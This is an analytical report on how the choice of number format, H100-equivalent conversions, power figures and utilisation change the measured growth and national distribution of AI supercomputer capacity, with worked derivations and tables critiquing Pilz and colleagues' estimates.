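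When Frontier opened, it was nearly twice as fast as the GPT-4 cluster in 16-bit OP/s, and even Eagle, eighteen months later, was about 1 per cent slower than Frontier. In Max OP/s, Frontier opened in second place, and systems from Tesla and Microsoft had both passed it by the end of 2023. The fastest AI supercomputer of mid-2022 therefore belonged to a US government laboratory by the first measure and to a company by the second.

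The effect is smaller across the whole dataset. Pilz and colleagues report that companies owned about 80 per cent of total speed in 2025 measured in 16-bit formats, or about 85 per cent in Max OP/s.

### How much a one-off doubling adds to a growth rate

The ratio of Max OP/s to 16-bit OP/s doubled from the V100 to the A100 and stayed the same with the H100. The effect of such a doubling on a fitted trend depends on when it happens. The following approximation is this report's own and does not come from Pilz and colleagues.

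Suppose new systems open at an even pace over a period of T years, and from some date on, every new system is twice as fast as the previous trend predicts. Let u be time, scaled to run from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and let c be the value of u when the doubling occurs. Define a step that equals 0 before the doubling and 1 after it.

In a straight-line fit, the slope that the step adds is its covariance with u divided by the variance of u. The average of u times the step is (1 − c²)/2. The average of u is 1/2 and the average of the step is 1 − c, so:

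covariance = (1 − c²)/2 − (1 − c)/2 = c(1 − c)/2

The variance of u is 1/12. Dividing by it gives 6c(1 − c). Since a doubling raises the natural logarithm of speed by ln 2, and the period lasts T years, the yearly slope rises by:

extra slope = 6c(1 − c) · ln 2 / T

The growth factor is then multiplied by e^(extra slope). A doubling at the start or end of the period has almost no effect, because nearly all systems fall on the same side of it. The effect is greatest at the midpoint, where 6c(1 − c) equals 1.5.

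| Length of period | Time of the doubling | c | Increase in growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 years | May 2020, launch of the A100 | 0.22 | 12% |
| 6.2 years | Early 2022, the midpoint | 0.50 | 18% |
| 6.2 years | Mid-2023 | 0.73 | 14% |
| 6.2 years | December 2024, release of DeepSeek-V3 | 0.97 | 2% |
| 2 years | Midpoint | 0.50 | 68% |

The first row is close to the actual gap of about 12 per cent between 2.69 and 3.00. The match should not be taken too literally, because companies did not open systems at an even pace or all switch to A100s in the month of the launch. But it suggests that one doubling early in the period is enough to explain the gap.

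A better measure would count 8-bit speed only from the time developers trained in it, and the same formula gives a rough estimate of the resulting growth rate. If owners of leading company systems switched at the end of 2024, the rate would be about 2.74 a year, much closer to the 16-bit figure than to 3.00. If they switched in mid-2023, it would be about 3.07. That is higher than the Max OP/s rate, even though this measure counts less 8-bit speed, because the doubling would fall closer to the middle of the period.

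Those figures assume that 8-bit training is twice as fast. If the gain is instead 1.33-fold, as Nvidia measured, ln 1.33 replaces ln 2 in the formula, and the two estimates fall to about 2.71 and 2.84. Nvidia measured that gain on one small model, so it is weak evidence for the largest training runs. Still, the estimates support using 16-bit OP/s for the period up to March 2025, though it probably understates growth a little.

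The two measures grow at the same rate as long as new leading systems all use chips with the same ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed. In later periods, Nvidia's Rubin changes that ratio, because its FP8 speed is 4.4 times its 16-bit speed, while the B200's is twice. Replacing B200s with Rubin chips therefore raises Max OP/s 2.2 times as much as 16-bit OP/s. If that happened at the midpoint of a two-year trend, the growth factor would be about 80 per cent higher for Max OP/s than for 16-bit OP/s (calculated here). Adding 4-bit formats to the measure would create another, earlier jump, because the B200 already runs FP4 at twice its FP8 speed.

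### Comparing supercomputers with training runs

Pilz and colleagues set aside their usual 16-bit measure when they ask whether supercomputers have kept pace with the largest training runs. They take the training totals from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which records the number of operations without regard to format. An 8-bit operation adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one. To compare these totals with the speed of supercomputers, the researchers convert each into the speed that the run required:

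required speed = total operations / (duration in seconds × 0.40)

The factor of 0.40 is their assumed utilisation, the share of theoretical peak that training achieves. At that utilisation, a run of 10^25 operations over 100 days would require a system with a theoretical peak of about 2.9 × 10^18 operations per second (calculated here).

The speed required by the largest training runs grew 3.4-fold a year, and the Max OP/s of leading company systems grew 3.0-fold. The p-value for the difference is 0.18, so if the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18 per cent of the time. Pilz and colleagues conclude that supercomputer growth has been consistent with the growth of training runs. They also find that, throughout the period, the largest company systems had about ten times the speed that the largest known runs required.

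The conclusion depends on the measure. At the 16-bit rate of 2.69, training requirements would have outgrown supercomputers by a factor of 4.2 between January 2019 and March 2025, compared with 2.2 at the Max OP/s rate. The 16-bit difference would probably also be statistically significant. If the errors in the two trends are independent, the published intervals and the p-value of 0.18 imply a p-value of roughly 0.01 for the 16-bit comparison (calculated here). In a footnote, the researchers limit their conclusion to company systems and to speed across formats.

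Using Max OP/s makes sense if developers ran some of the training in 8 bits. Suppose a company trains a model in FP8 on H100s and finishes sooner than it could have in BF16. The recorded total includes the 8-bit operations, so the required speed reflects the faster arithmetic. If the analyst counted only 16-bit speed, the system would seem to have had less capacity than the training used.

But most training runs in this period probably used 16-bit formats, and for those runs Max OP/s overstates the available speed, because a system of H100s cannot use its 8-bit speed for a run in BF16. If the systems have to do the work in 16 bits, the tenfold margin over the largest runs shrinks to about fivefold for A100 and H100 systems but stays at tenfold for V100 systems. Part of the apparent ability of supercomputers to keep up with the largest runs may therefore come from 8-bit speed that the runs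 did not use.

Two series are comparable only if they count operations in the same way. Here, that would mean comparing each training run with the speed of supercomputers in the format the run used. Developers often do not disclose the format, so a practical alternative is to use both measures and report both results. The finding of "no significant difference" holds for one measure but probably not for the other.

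The same caution applies to comparisons between AI supercomputers and traditional ones. Pilz and colleagues contrast their annual growth factor of 2.5, for 16-bit arithmetic, with an estimate of 1.45, for 64-bit arithmetic, for the fastest machine on the TOP500 list between 1994 and 2023. They attribute the gap to AI-specific chips and faster growth in investment, but the advantage of those chips is largest in lower-precision formats.

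The choice of number format can greatly change how two supercomputers compare. Eagle is about 1.3 times as fast as Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs, on the 64-bit test that TOP500 uses, but its theoretical 8-bit speed is almost seven times Fugaku's.

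## Converting different chips into one unit

Analysts who add up chips from several makers and generations usually convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. The result depends on the number format in which the analyst compares the chips' speeds, such as 16-bit or 8-bit.

### H100-equivalents step by step

Pilz and colleagues convert a whole system at once. They take its speed in the lowest precision its chips support, considering 32-, 16- and 8-bit formats, and divide by the H100's 8-bit speed:

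H100-equivalents = system speed in its lowest precision / (1.979 × 10^15 operations per second)

Microsoft's GPT-4 cluster, for example, had a Max OP/s of 1.56 × 10^19. Dividing by the H100's speed gives about 7,900 H100-equivalents, so each of its roughly 25,000 A100s counts as about 0.32 of an H100.

Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales use a slightly different rule, which takes each chip's highest rated speed in any format of 8 bits or more. The two rules agree on the A100, H100 and B200, whose fastest eligible format is 8-bit. They differ on the V100, which runs INT8 at half its 16-bit speed. A V100 is worth 0.06 of an H100 under Epoch AI's rule and 0.03 under a literal reading of the other rule. The literal reading is ambiguous for the B300, which is worth 2.3 H100s in FP8 but less than 0.1 in INT8.

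The next table compares Epoch AI's rule, labelled "8-bit rule", with a 16-bit rule that divides a chip's 16-bit speed by the H100's. The values were calculated for this report from the chipmakers' dense speeds.

| Chip | 16-bit rule | 8-bit rule |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| AMD MI250X | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| H100 | 1 | 1 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 |

A V100 or MI250X counts for half as much under the 8-bit rule because its best speed stays the same while the H100's doubles. The A100 and B200 count for as much as before because their best speeds also double.

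Summit's 27,648 V100s equal about 3,500 H100s under the 16-bit rule and 1,750 under the 8-bit rule. Colossus has 200,000 H100-equivalents under both. The increase from Summit to Colossus is therefore 57-fold under the 16-bit rule, or a factor of 1.9 a year, and 115-fold under the 8-bit rule, or a factor of 2.2 a year (calculated here).

Under the 8-bit rule, the trend in H100-equivalents is the Max OP/s trend expressed in a different unit. For leading company systems, it shows growth of 3.0-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold. If a chart is labelled only "H100-equivalents", readers cannot tell which rate applies.

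### The United States and China

The choice of unit also changes how far the United States appears to lead China. Pilz and colleagues give totals for the systems in their dataset that were operating in March 2025. The last column and last row of the table were calculated for this report.

| | H100-equivalents | 16-bit FLOP/s | 16-bit FLOP/s per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 850,000 | 9.1 × 10^20 | 1.07 × 10^15 |
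| China | 110,000 | 1.9 × 10^20 | 1.73 × 10^15 |
| European Union | 50,000 | 5.6 × 10^19 | 1.12 × 10^15 |
| United States ÷ China | 7.7 | 4.8 | |

The paper's text describes the US total as "almost 9 times larger" than China's, which matches neither column. Rounding can't explain the mismatch, because the rounded figures allow a ratio of at most about 8.1 in H100-equivalents. The text also puts the US total at 17 times the EU's, which does match the H100-equivalent figures.

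The last column shows where the two measures differ. An H100 performs 0.99 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so a country would have that value if all its chips doubled their speed at 8 bits, and 1.98 × 10^15 if its systems got no credit for faster 8-bit arithmetic. The United States and the EU are close to the lower value, and China is much closer to the upper one.

A short calculation turns this into a share. Let F be a country's total 16-bit speed and s the part of it in systems that get no credit for faster 8-bit arithmetic. If all other systems run twice as fast at 8 bits, then:

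H100-equivalents = F · (2 − s) / (1.979 × 10^15)

Solving for s gives about 0.85 for China and 0.15 for the United States (calculated here).

Most of the 85 per cent must come from newer systems. Old chips could explain some of it, since V100s gain nothing at 8 bits, but the Chinese systems in the dataset at the end of 2021 had a combined 16-bit speed of only 1.9 × 10^19, a tenth of the March 2025 total. Unlike the V100, Huawei's Ascend 910B, one of the main Chinese AI chips, runs 8-bit arithmetic at twice its 16-bit speed.

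A more likely explanation is that many Chinese systems have no recorded 8-bit speed. Pilz and colleagues do not draw this inference themselves, but they report that they often lacked the chip type for Chinese systems, and without it nobody can look up the missing speed. In Epoch AI's published dataset, at least two large Chinese systems have a 16-bit speed but no 8-bit one. At least one other has an 8-bit speed but no 16-bit one, so it adds to China's H100-equivalents but not to its 16-bit total.

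If every Chinese system ran twice as fast at 8 bits, China would have about 192,000 H100-equivalents and the US lead would shrink to 4.4-fold (calculated here). However, Chinese announcements often state a speed without its precision, so some of the speeds recorded as 16-bit may be 8-bit speeds. Dividing those by the H100's 8-bit speed gives the correct number of H100-equivalents. The figure of 110,000 could then be roughly correct, and the 16-bit total would be too high. The size of the US lead therefore remains uncertain even when all chips are converted into one unit.

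Epoch AI's published country shares for 417 systems use 16-bit speed throughout, which avoids the conversion. In these figures, the United States has 74.5 per cent and China 14.1 per cent, a ratio of 5.3. Unlabelled speeds could still distort the shares.

For chip sales, Epoch AI fills such gaps with an assumption. Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for the Ascend 910C, the 910B's successor, so Epoch AI assumes that it is twice the 16-bit speed. With this assumption, Huawei's sales rose from 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 530,000 in 2025, a 2.9-fold increase. The 910C accounted for 40,000 in 2024 and 460,000 in 2025. If Epoch AI had used the 910C's 16-bit speed instead, the totals would be about 160,000 and 300,000, a 1.9-fold increase (calculated here). The assumption has a large effect on growth because the 910C made up less than a quarter of the total in 2024 but most of it in 2025.

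### Total processing performance

US export controls use a unit that treats formats differently. Total processing performance, or TPP, multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Under the definition the US Commerce Department adopted in October 2023, a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations, as they do on data sheets. Exporters must use dense speeds, and a chip's highest score across formats is the one that counts. A score of 4,800 was enough to bring a chip under the controls on exports to China, and chips with lower scores could also qualify if their performance per unit of area was high enough.

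The scores in the table are this report's own calculations, made by applying the formula to the speeds given earlier for each chip. An H100 scores about 15,800 at both 16 and 8 bits because its speed doubles when the number of bits halves.

| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 496 | – |
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | – |
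| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

The B300 breaks the pattern at 4 bits, the only column here in which it scores higher than the B200. Because each chip's highest score is the one that counts, the B300's score is 50 per cent higher than the B200's, although both chips convert to the same number of H100-equivalents under the 8-bit rule. Rubin breaks the pattern at 8 bits, where its score is more than twice its 16-bit score.

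For systems of V100s, A100s and H100s, TPP is 16 times the 16-bit speed. TPP for such systems would therefore grow at the 16-bit rate, without the extra growth that Max OP/s shows when owners move from V100s to A100s. From the V100 to Rubin, however, TPP rises 70-fold over nine years. That is 1.60-fold a year, compared with 1.47-fold for 16-bit speed and 1.87-fold for speed in each chip's fastest format (calculated here).

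The formula also helps to check doubtful specifications. If a chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, both speeds should give the same score. The 910B's figures are consistent, since its commonly quoted 16-bit speed of 320 trillion operations per second gives 5,120, the score that Epoch AI cites from the investment firm Bernstein. But figures for the Siyuan 590, a chip from the Chinese company Cambricon, conflict. Its reported 8-bit speed of 512 trillion gives 4,096, its reported 16-bit speed of 345 trillion gives 5,520, and Bernstein's score is 4,493. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit figure, which makes the chip worth 0.26 H100s. Doubling the 16-bit figure would make it worth 0.35.

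### OpenAI's fleet in gigawatts and in H100-equivalents

Companies often report their computing capacity as electrical power. OpenAI disclosed that its fleet, which it mostly rents from cloud providers, grew from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into H100-equivalents. The last column was calculated for this report.

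| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917 |

Power roughly tripled each year, while computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025. Over the two years, power grew 9.5-fold and computing capacity 17-fold, so computing capacity per megawatt grew 1.8-fold, or about 1.33-fold a year.

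The H100-equivalents are not a second set of observations. Epoch AI derived them from the power figures with a model, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips and tends to keep them for several years, so the model treats each year's added power as a purchase of new Nvidia chips. The conversion has four steps:

1. Decide what the disclosed power covers. The model gives a 90 per cent chance that it means the power of the computing equipment alone. Otherwise it includes cooling and other building needs, and the model reduces it accordingly.
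2. Divide each year's added power among chip types in proportion to Nvidia's sales, allowing about one quarter between sale and use.
3. Divide the power for each type by the power that one installed chip needs.
4. Convert the chips into H100-equivalents under the 8-bit rule and add them up.

In Epoch AI's illustration, Nvidia sells a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million A100s that need 1,000 watts each, so the H100s account for 60 per cent of the total power needed. If OpenAI adds 100 megawatts that year, the model assigns 60 megawatts to H100s and 40 to A100s. That is enough for 40,000 chips of each type, equivalent to about 52,600 H100s. The chip counts and the H100 equivalent were calculated for this report.

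Using the model's actual power figures, a megawatt supports about 340 H100-equivalents if the chips are A100s, 690 if they are H100s and 1,210 if they are in GB200 systems, which contain B200s (all three figures calculated here). Both series would have grown at the same rate if the mix of chips had stayed the same, so the faster growth in H100-equivalents comes from the modelled shift towards newer chips.

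Nvidia's GB300 systems, which contain B300s, provide about 1,140 H100-equivalents per megawatt, slightly fewer than the GB200 systems they replaced. They need more power, and the 8-bit rule excludes their faster 4-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI checked the power model against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the estimated rate of spending at the end of each year by rental prices gives 506,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 1.64 million for 2025. The 2025 figure is close to the power model's 1.74 million. But growth during 2025 is 3.2-fold by the spending method and 4.5-fold by the power model (calculated here), so the check supports the estimate of the fleet's size better than the estimate of its growth. The two methods' uncertainty ranges for 2024 overlap, and Epoch AI prefers the power model because it needs fewer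 assumptions.

The power series is also imprecise at the start, because OpenAI seems to have rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW. The 0.2 GW for 2023 could therefore be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. Even if the 2025 figure were exact, power could have grown between 7.6-fold and 12.7-fold over the two years, or between 2.8-fold and 3.6-fold a year (calculated here).

Power is also a poor guide when companies use different chips. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, or 74 per cent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's capacity at 1.19 million H100-equivalents, or 68 per cent of OpenAI's. Roughly half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, fewer than the mix of Nvidia and Google chips in the rest of its fleet.

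Anyone reporting power use needs to specify which equipment is included, just as anyone reporting chip speed needs to specify the number format. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents drawing over 10 GW, or roughly 1,500 per megawatt. OpenAI's fleet has 917 per megawatt, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the world figure counts only the chips' power and leaves out the rest of the servers and the data centres. A grid planner needs the power of the whole site, while someone estimating how many models a company can train needs its computing capacity and has to accept the extra assumptions made in converting chips to H100-equivalents.

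### When to redefine the unit

A total in H100-equivalents doesn't show which chips a company has or how much power they need. 100,000 H100-equivalents could be 317,000 A100s needing 294 megawatts, 100,000 H100s needing 145, or about 40,000 B200s in GB200 systems needing 83 (calculated here). The unit is also a poor guide to how well chips run finished models. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has about one-seventh of the H100's raw speed but matches it on some of that work because it has fast memory.

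A move to 4-bit training would make the 8-bit rule out of date, but replacing it is awkward because the H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic. One option is to divide a chip's 4-bit speed, where it has one, by the H100's 8-bit speed. The B200 would then count as 4.5 H100s, the B300 as 6.8 and Rubin as 17.7 (calculated here). The A100 would double from 0.32 to 0.63 because it supports 4-bit integer arithmetic (INT4). The published 4-bit training runs used floating-point formats, so a sensible 4-bit rule would exclude integer speeds.

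Theoretical peaks would still exaggerate the gain, because part of the work stays in BF16. Suppose that part is again 15 per cent of the operations on both chips, while Rubin does the rest in NVFP4 and the H100 does the rest in FP8. If each chip reaches its theoretical peak, the speeds in trillions of operations per second are:

Rubin: 1 / (0.15/4,000 + 0.85/35,000) ≈ 16,200

H100: 1 / (0.15/989 + 0.85/1,979) ≈ 1,720

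On this workload, one Rubin is equivalent to 9.4 H100s (calculated here). That is close to the 8.8 given by the current 8-bit rule and about half the 17.7 given by the theoretical 4-bit speed. For Rubin, at least, there is little reason to change the rule until developers can do nearly all of a training run in 4 bits. The case for changing it is stronger for the B300, because its 4-bit speed is three times its FP8 speed and the 8-bit rule ignores the difference.

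Anyone who changes the rule also has to recalculate the earlier years. Otherwise, a fleet of only B200s would double in H100-equivalents on the day of the switch without adding any chips. If the fleet had also tripled in size that year, it would appear to have grown sixfold. Publishing the count of each chip type alongside the total lets other analysts redo the conversion when training formats change.

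## Advertised peak speed and the work chips actually deliver

16-bit OP/s, Max OP/s and H100-equivalents are all based on theoretical peak speed, which no system reaches on real work. Developers have reported using between about 20 and 50 per cent of peak in large training runs. Utilisation can fall below 1 per cent when a chip generates text for a single user. The gap between peak and actual speed has probably changed too slowly to move the growth rate of training systems far from 2.5x a year. The gap matters much more for running finished models, where memory often limits speed.

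### The TOP500 list and its test

TOP500 has published measured supercomputer speeds since 1993. Owners run LINPACK, a program that solves a large system of linear equations with as many unknowns as equations. It eliminates the unknowns one by one, as in school algebra, then works backwards to find their values. Solving n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and the score is that count divided by the running time. Ten million equations would take about 6.7 × 10^20 operations, or about twenty minutes on Microsoft's Eagle (calculated here). The test uses 64-bit numbers, which keep rounding errors small over so many steps.

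The list gives two speeds for each machine. Rmax is its best LINPACK score, and Rpeak is its theoretical peak in 64-bit arithmetic. The table compares Eagle with Japan's Fugaku in operations per second.

| | Eagle | Fugaku | Eagle ÷ Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rpeak, 64-bit | 8.5 × 10^17 | 5.4 × 10^17 | 1.6 |
| Rmax, 64-bit | 5.6 × 10^17 | 4.4 × 10^17 | 1.3 |
| Theoretical peak, 8-bit | 2.9 × 10^19 | 4.3 × 10^18 | 6.7 |

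Eagle's measured speed is 66 per cent of its 64-bit theoretical peak and Fugaku's is 82 per cent, so comparing measured speeds instead of advertised ones cuts Eagle's lead by about a fifth. Changing the number format has a far larger effect, as switching from 64-bit to 8-bit theoretical peak multiplies the lead by more than four.

Most AI supercomputers are absent from the list. Entry is voluntary, and Pilz and colleagues point out that running LINPACK diverts machine time and engineers from more profitable work. Companies sometimes publish promotional posts about their systems instead, but often stay vague about the number and size of the largest ones to limit what competitors learn. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to reduce scrutiny and avoid US sanctions.

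LINPACK also ranks AI machines badly. Speeds in different number formats used to rise together, but tensor cores sped up the short formats much more than the long ones. El Capitan topped the LINPACK ranking in November 2024 but had only 22 per cent of Colossus's speed on the measure that Pilz and colleagues use.

The growth factor of 1.45 for TOP500's fastest machine, from Benhari and colleagues (2024), is not directly comparable with 2.5. (A footnote in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also gives 2.35, which is inconsistent with the doubling time of 1.87 years stated there.) Besides covering a different kind of machine, the 1.45 figure is based on the 64-bit LINPACK scores of one record holder at a time over three decades, while the 2.5 figure is based on the 16-bit theoretical peaks of every system that entered the top ten over six years.

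A closer comparison uses record holders over nearly the same years. The LINPACK record rose from 1.44 × 10^17 for Summit in November 2018 to 1.74 × 10^18 for El Capitan in November 2024, which is 1.5-fold a year (calculated here). The 16-bit record grew 1.9-fold a year from Summit to Colossus. AI machines still grew faster, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the growth rates of 2.5 and 1.45.

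### Measured tests in shorter formats

HPL-MxP adapts LINPACK to AI chips. It does most of the elimination in a low-precision format such as FP16, then repeatedly corrects the rough answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. The score is the operation count of the ordinary LINPACK test divided by the running time. Fugaku scored 2.0 × 10^18 operations per second, about 4.5 times its LINPACK result.

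MLPerf, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is closer to actual AI work. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a set level of accuracy. The result is a time rather than a number of operations per second, and it often covers only the part of the system that the owner entered.

Pilz and colleagues write that neither test is widely used, and that MLPerf's voluntary entries are too few for reliable trends. A long series would be hard to build even with more entries, because the organisers have to keep changing the tests. In 2025 MLCommons replaced its GPT-3 training test with one based on a newer Meta model. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis adds in *About InferenceX*, which introduces its own benchmark, that participants often submit software built specially for a test, so the results do not reflect ordinary use.

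### Utilisation in large training runs

Without a standard test, analysts rely on what developers disclose about their own runs. The usual calculation starts from the number of tokens a system processes each second:

utilisation = (operations per token × tokens per second) / theoretical peak

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to run the model and four to work out corrections to the weights. Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on up to 16,384 H100s, has 405 billion weights, so it needs about 2.4 trillion operations per token. Meta reported about 400 trillion operations per second per chip at full scale, a utilisation of 41 per cent. At that rate, the whole system would process 2.7 million tokens a second (calculated here).

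The first four figures in the table come from Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model, and the fifth comes from Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3. The last figure was calculated for this report from the chip-hours, active weights and tokens in DeepSeek's technical report.

| Model | Year | Chip | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100 | 21% |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 2021 | TPU v3 | 33% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 2021 | A100 | 30% |
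| PaLM | 2022 | TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | H100 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | H800 | 35% |

These percentages depend on which calculations are counted and which peak speed is used. Developers often have chips repeat some calculations to save memory, and the figures leave out this repeated work. Including it raises PaLM's utilisation to 58 per cent. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 is calculated against the 16-bit theoretical peak of the H800, an export version of the H100. But DeepSeek did most of the matrix arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format, and utilisation is only 17 per cent when calculated against the 8-bit peak.

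Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. Colossus could perform that many in 26 minutes at its theoretical peak, or in 65 minutes at 40 per cent utilisation (calculated here).

### Where the rest of the speed goes

Much of the loss comes from communication between chips. No single chip can hold a large model, so developers divide it among many, which exchange partial results at every layer and combine their corrections after every training step. Jung (2025), in *Compute Can't Handle the Truth*, writes that this traffic often takes up most of the running time at large scale. Jung works for Panmnesia, an interconnect developer, and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

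Chips also wait for one another. Suppose a developer divides a model's layers among p groups of chips and sends m small batches of data through them in turn. The last group can't start until the first batch has passed through all the others, and the first group finishes early. In the simplest schedule, the idle share of the time is:

idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 16 groups, chips stand idle 19 per cent of the time if there are 64 batches and 48 per cent if there are 16 (calculated here). Developers use cleverer schedules to reduce this idle time, but utilisation still tends to fall as systems grow. If the total data per training step stays fixed, doubling the number of chips leaves fewer batches for each set of groups, which increases the idle share in the formula. Meta gave this explanation for the fall in utilisation on Llama 3 405B from 43 per cent on 8,192 chips to 41 per cent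 on 16,384.

Some steps in training do little arithmetic on each number they read, so the tensor cores sit idle until data arrives from memory. Poorly tuned software adds delays. Hardware failures also halt training, although utilisation figures usually leave out this lost time. Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, but kept the system doing useful work more than 90 per cent of the time.

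Better software can recover much of the lost speed without new hardware. According to SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025), utilisation in training a model of GPT-3's size on H100s rose between January and December 2024 from 34 to 54 per cent in BF16 and from 29.5 to 39.5 per cent in FP8. The BF16 software improved more, so FP8 training went from 1.7 times as fast as BF16 to 1.5 times as fast over the year (calculated here).

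### How a drift in utilisation changes the growth rate

A constant gap between theoretical and delivered speed leaves the growth rate unchanged, so only a drift matters. If utilisation moves from u₁ to u₂ over t years, then:

growth in delivered speed = growth in theoretical peak × (u₂ / u₁)^(1/t)

The table applies this to growth of 2.54 a year over six years (calculated here).

| Utilisation at start | Utilisation at end | Growth in delivered speed per year |
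|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.54 |
| 50% | 35% | 2.39 |
| 21% | 41% | 2.84 |
| 50% | 12% | 2.00 |

Even if utilisation fell from 50 to 35 per cent, the growth rate would drop only to about 2.4. For it to drop to 2.0, utilisation would have to fall to 12 per cent, far below any figure developers have reported for recent large runs.

The training figures suggest that utilisation has, if anything, risen, from 21 per cent for GPT-3 to 46 per cent for PaLM, after which it stopped rising. But these figures come from a handful of runs by different companies on different chips, and developers with poor utilisation have little reason to publish it. A rise would also affect the comparison between training runs and supercomputers, for which Pilz and colleagues assume 40 per cent utilisation throughout. If utilisation was 21 per cent for GPT-3, training it required a system almost twice as fast as that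 assumption implies, and the speed required for the largest runs has grown more slowly than 3.4-fold a year.

Larger systems, however, tend to have lower utilisation, which slows growth in delivered speed. If every doubling in the number of chips cut utilisation by the same proportion as Meta's fall from 43 to 41 per cent, the 1.6-fold yearly growth in chip numbers would reduce yearly growth in delivered speed from 2.54-fold to about 2.46-fold (calculated here). LINPACK results suggest a similar effect. Summit reached 71 per cent of its theoretical peak in November 2018 and El Capitan 63 per cent six years later, which lowers the yearly growth factor by about 2 per cent.

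New chips deliver less of their peak speed at first because their software is immature. SemiAnalysis reported in August 2025 that nobody was yet using Nvidia's GB200 racks for the largest training runs, because of reliability problems and unfinished software. A dataset that counts a system's full theoretical peak from its opening day therefore records the capacity too early. If every generation of chips has a similar delay, this shifts the trend line in time without changing its slope.

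### Why arithmetic speed is a poor guide to running models

Running a trained model, called inference, has two stages. The chip first processes all the prompt's tokens together, which is called prefill. It then generates the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again at every step.

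An example in *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* shows the effect. A model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit weights runs on 20 H100s for one user. Each token takes 3.2 trillion operations, which the chips can perform in about 0.08 milliseconds at their dense 8-bit speed. But they must also read 1.6 terabytes of weights at about 60 terabytes a second, which takes 27 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are busy 0.3 per cent of the time. (The original example uses a higher speed for the H100 and arrives at 0.2 per cent.)

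Providers reduce the waste by serving many users at once, since one reading of the weights can produce a token for each of them. With 8-bit weights, each byte read supports two operations per user, so the number of users needed to keep the arithmetic circuits busy is:

users = operations per second / (2 × bytes read per second)

The next table applies this formula to four chips, ignoring the memory traffic for each user's conversation. The memory speeds for the H100, H200 and B200 come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the H20's comes from Nvidia.

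| Chip | 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 37 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 206 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8.0 | 281 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 295 |

Suppose an H20 and an H100 each run a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights. With 30 users, memory limits both chips, and the H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds per token, compared with 20.9 for the H100. With 300 users, arithmetic limits both, and the H20 takes 142 milliseconds, compared with 21 for the H100 (calculated here). The H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents in both cases, although it is roughly as fast as the H100 in the first and takes almost seven times as long in the second.

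Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a rack of 72 GB200 chips that runs Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion weights. Each of B users sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000 in reply. Over a full cycle of reading and writing, the two limits in milliseconds are about:

time for arithmetic = 1.5 × B

time for memory = 869 + 0.5 × B

The 869 milliseconds is the time needed to read the weights a thousand times, which is the same for one user as for hundreds. If the rack can overlap arithmetic and memory access, the slower of the two determines the total time. With 100 users, arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and memory access takes 919, so the arithmetic circuits are busy 16 per cent of the time (calculated here). Arithmetic takes longer than memory access only above about 870 users.

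Real chips fall short of both theoretical limits, especially memory bandwidth. When Epoch AI fitted its performance model to 111 measured runs of a closely related language model, chips achieved 65 per cent of their arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their memory bandwidth. Putting those percentages into the two formulas moves the crossover from 870 users to about 4,500 (calculated here, ignoring fixed delays and techniques that produce several tokens per reading). Memory is therefore the limit over a wider range of user numbers than it would be at the advertised speeds.

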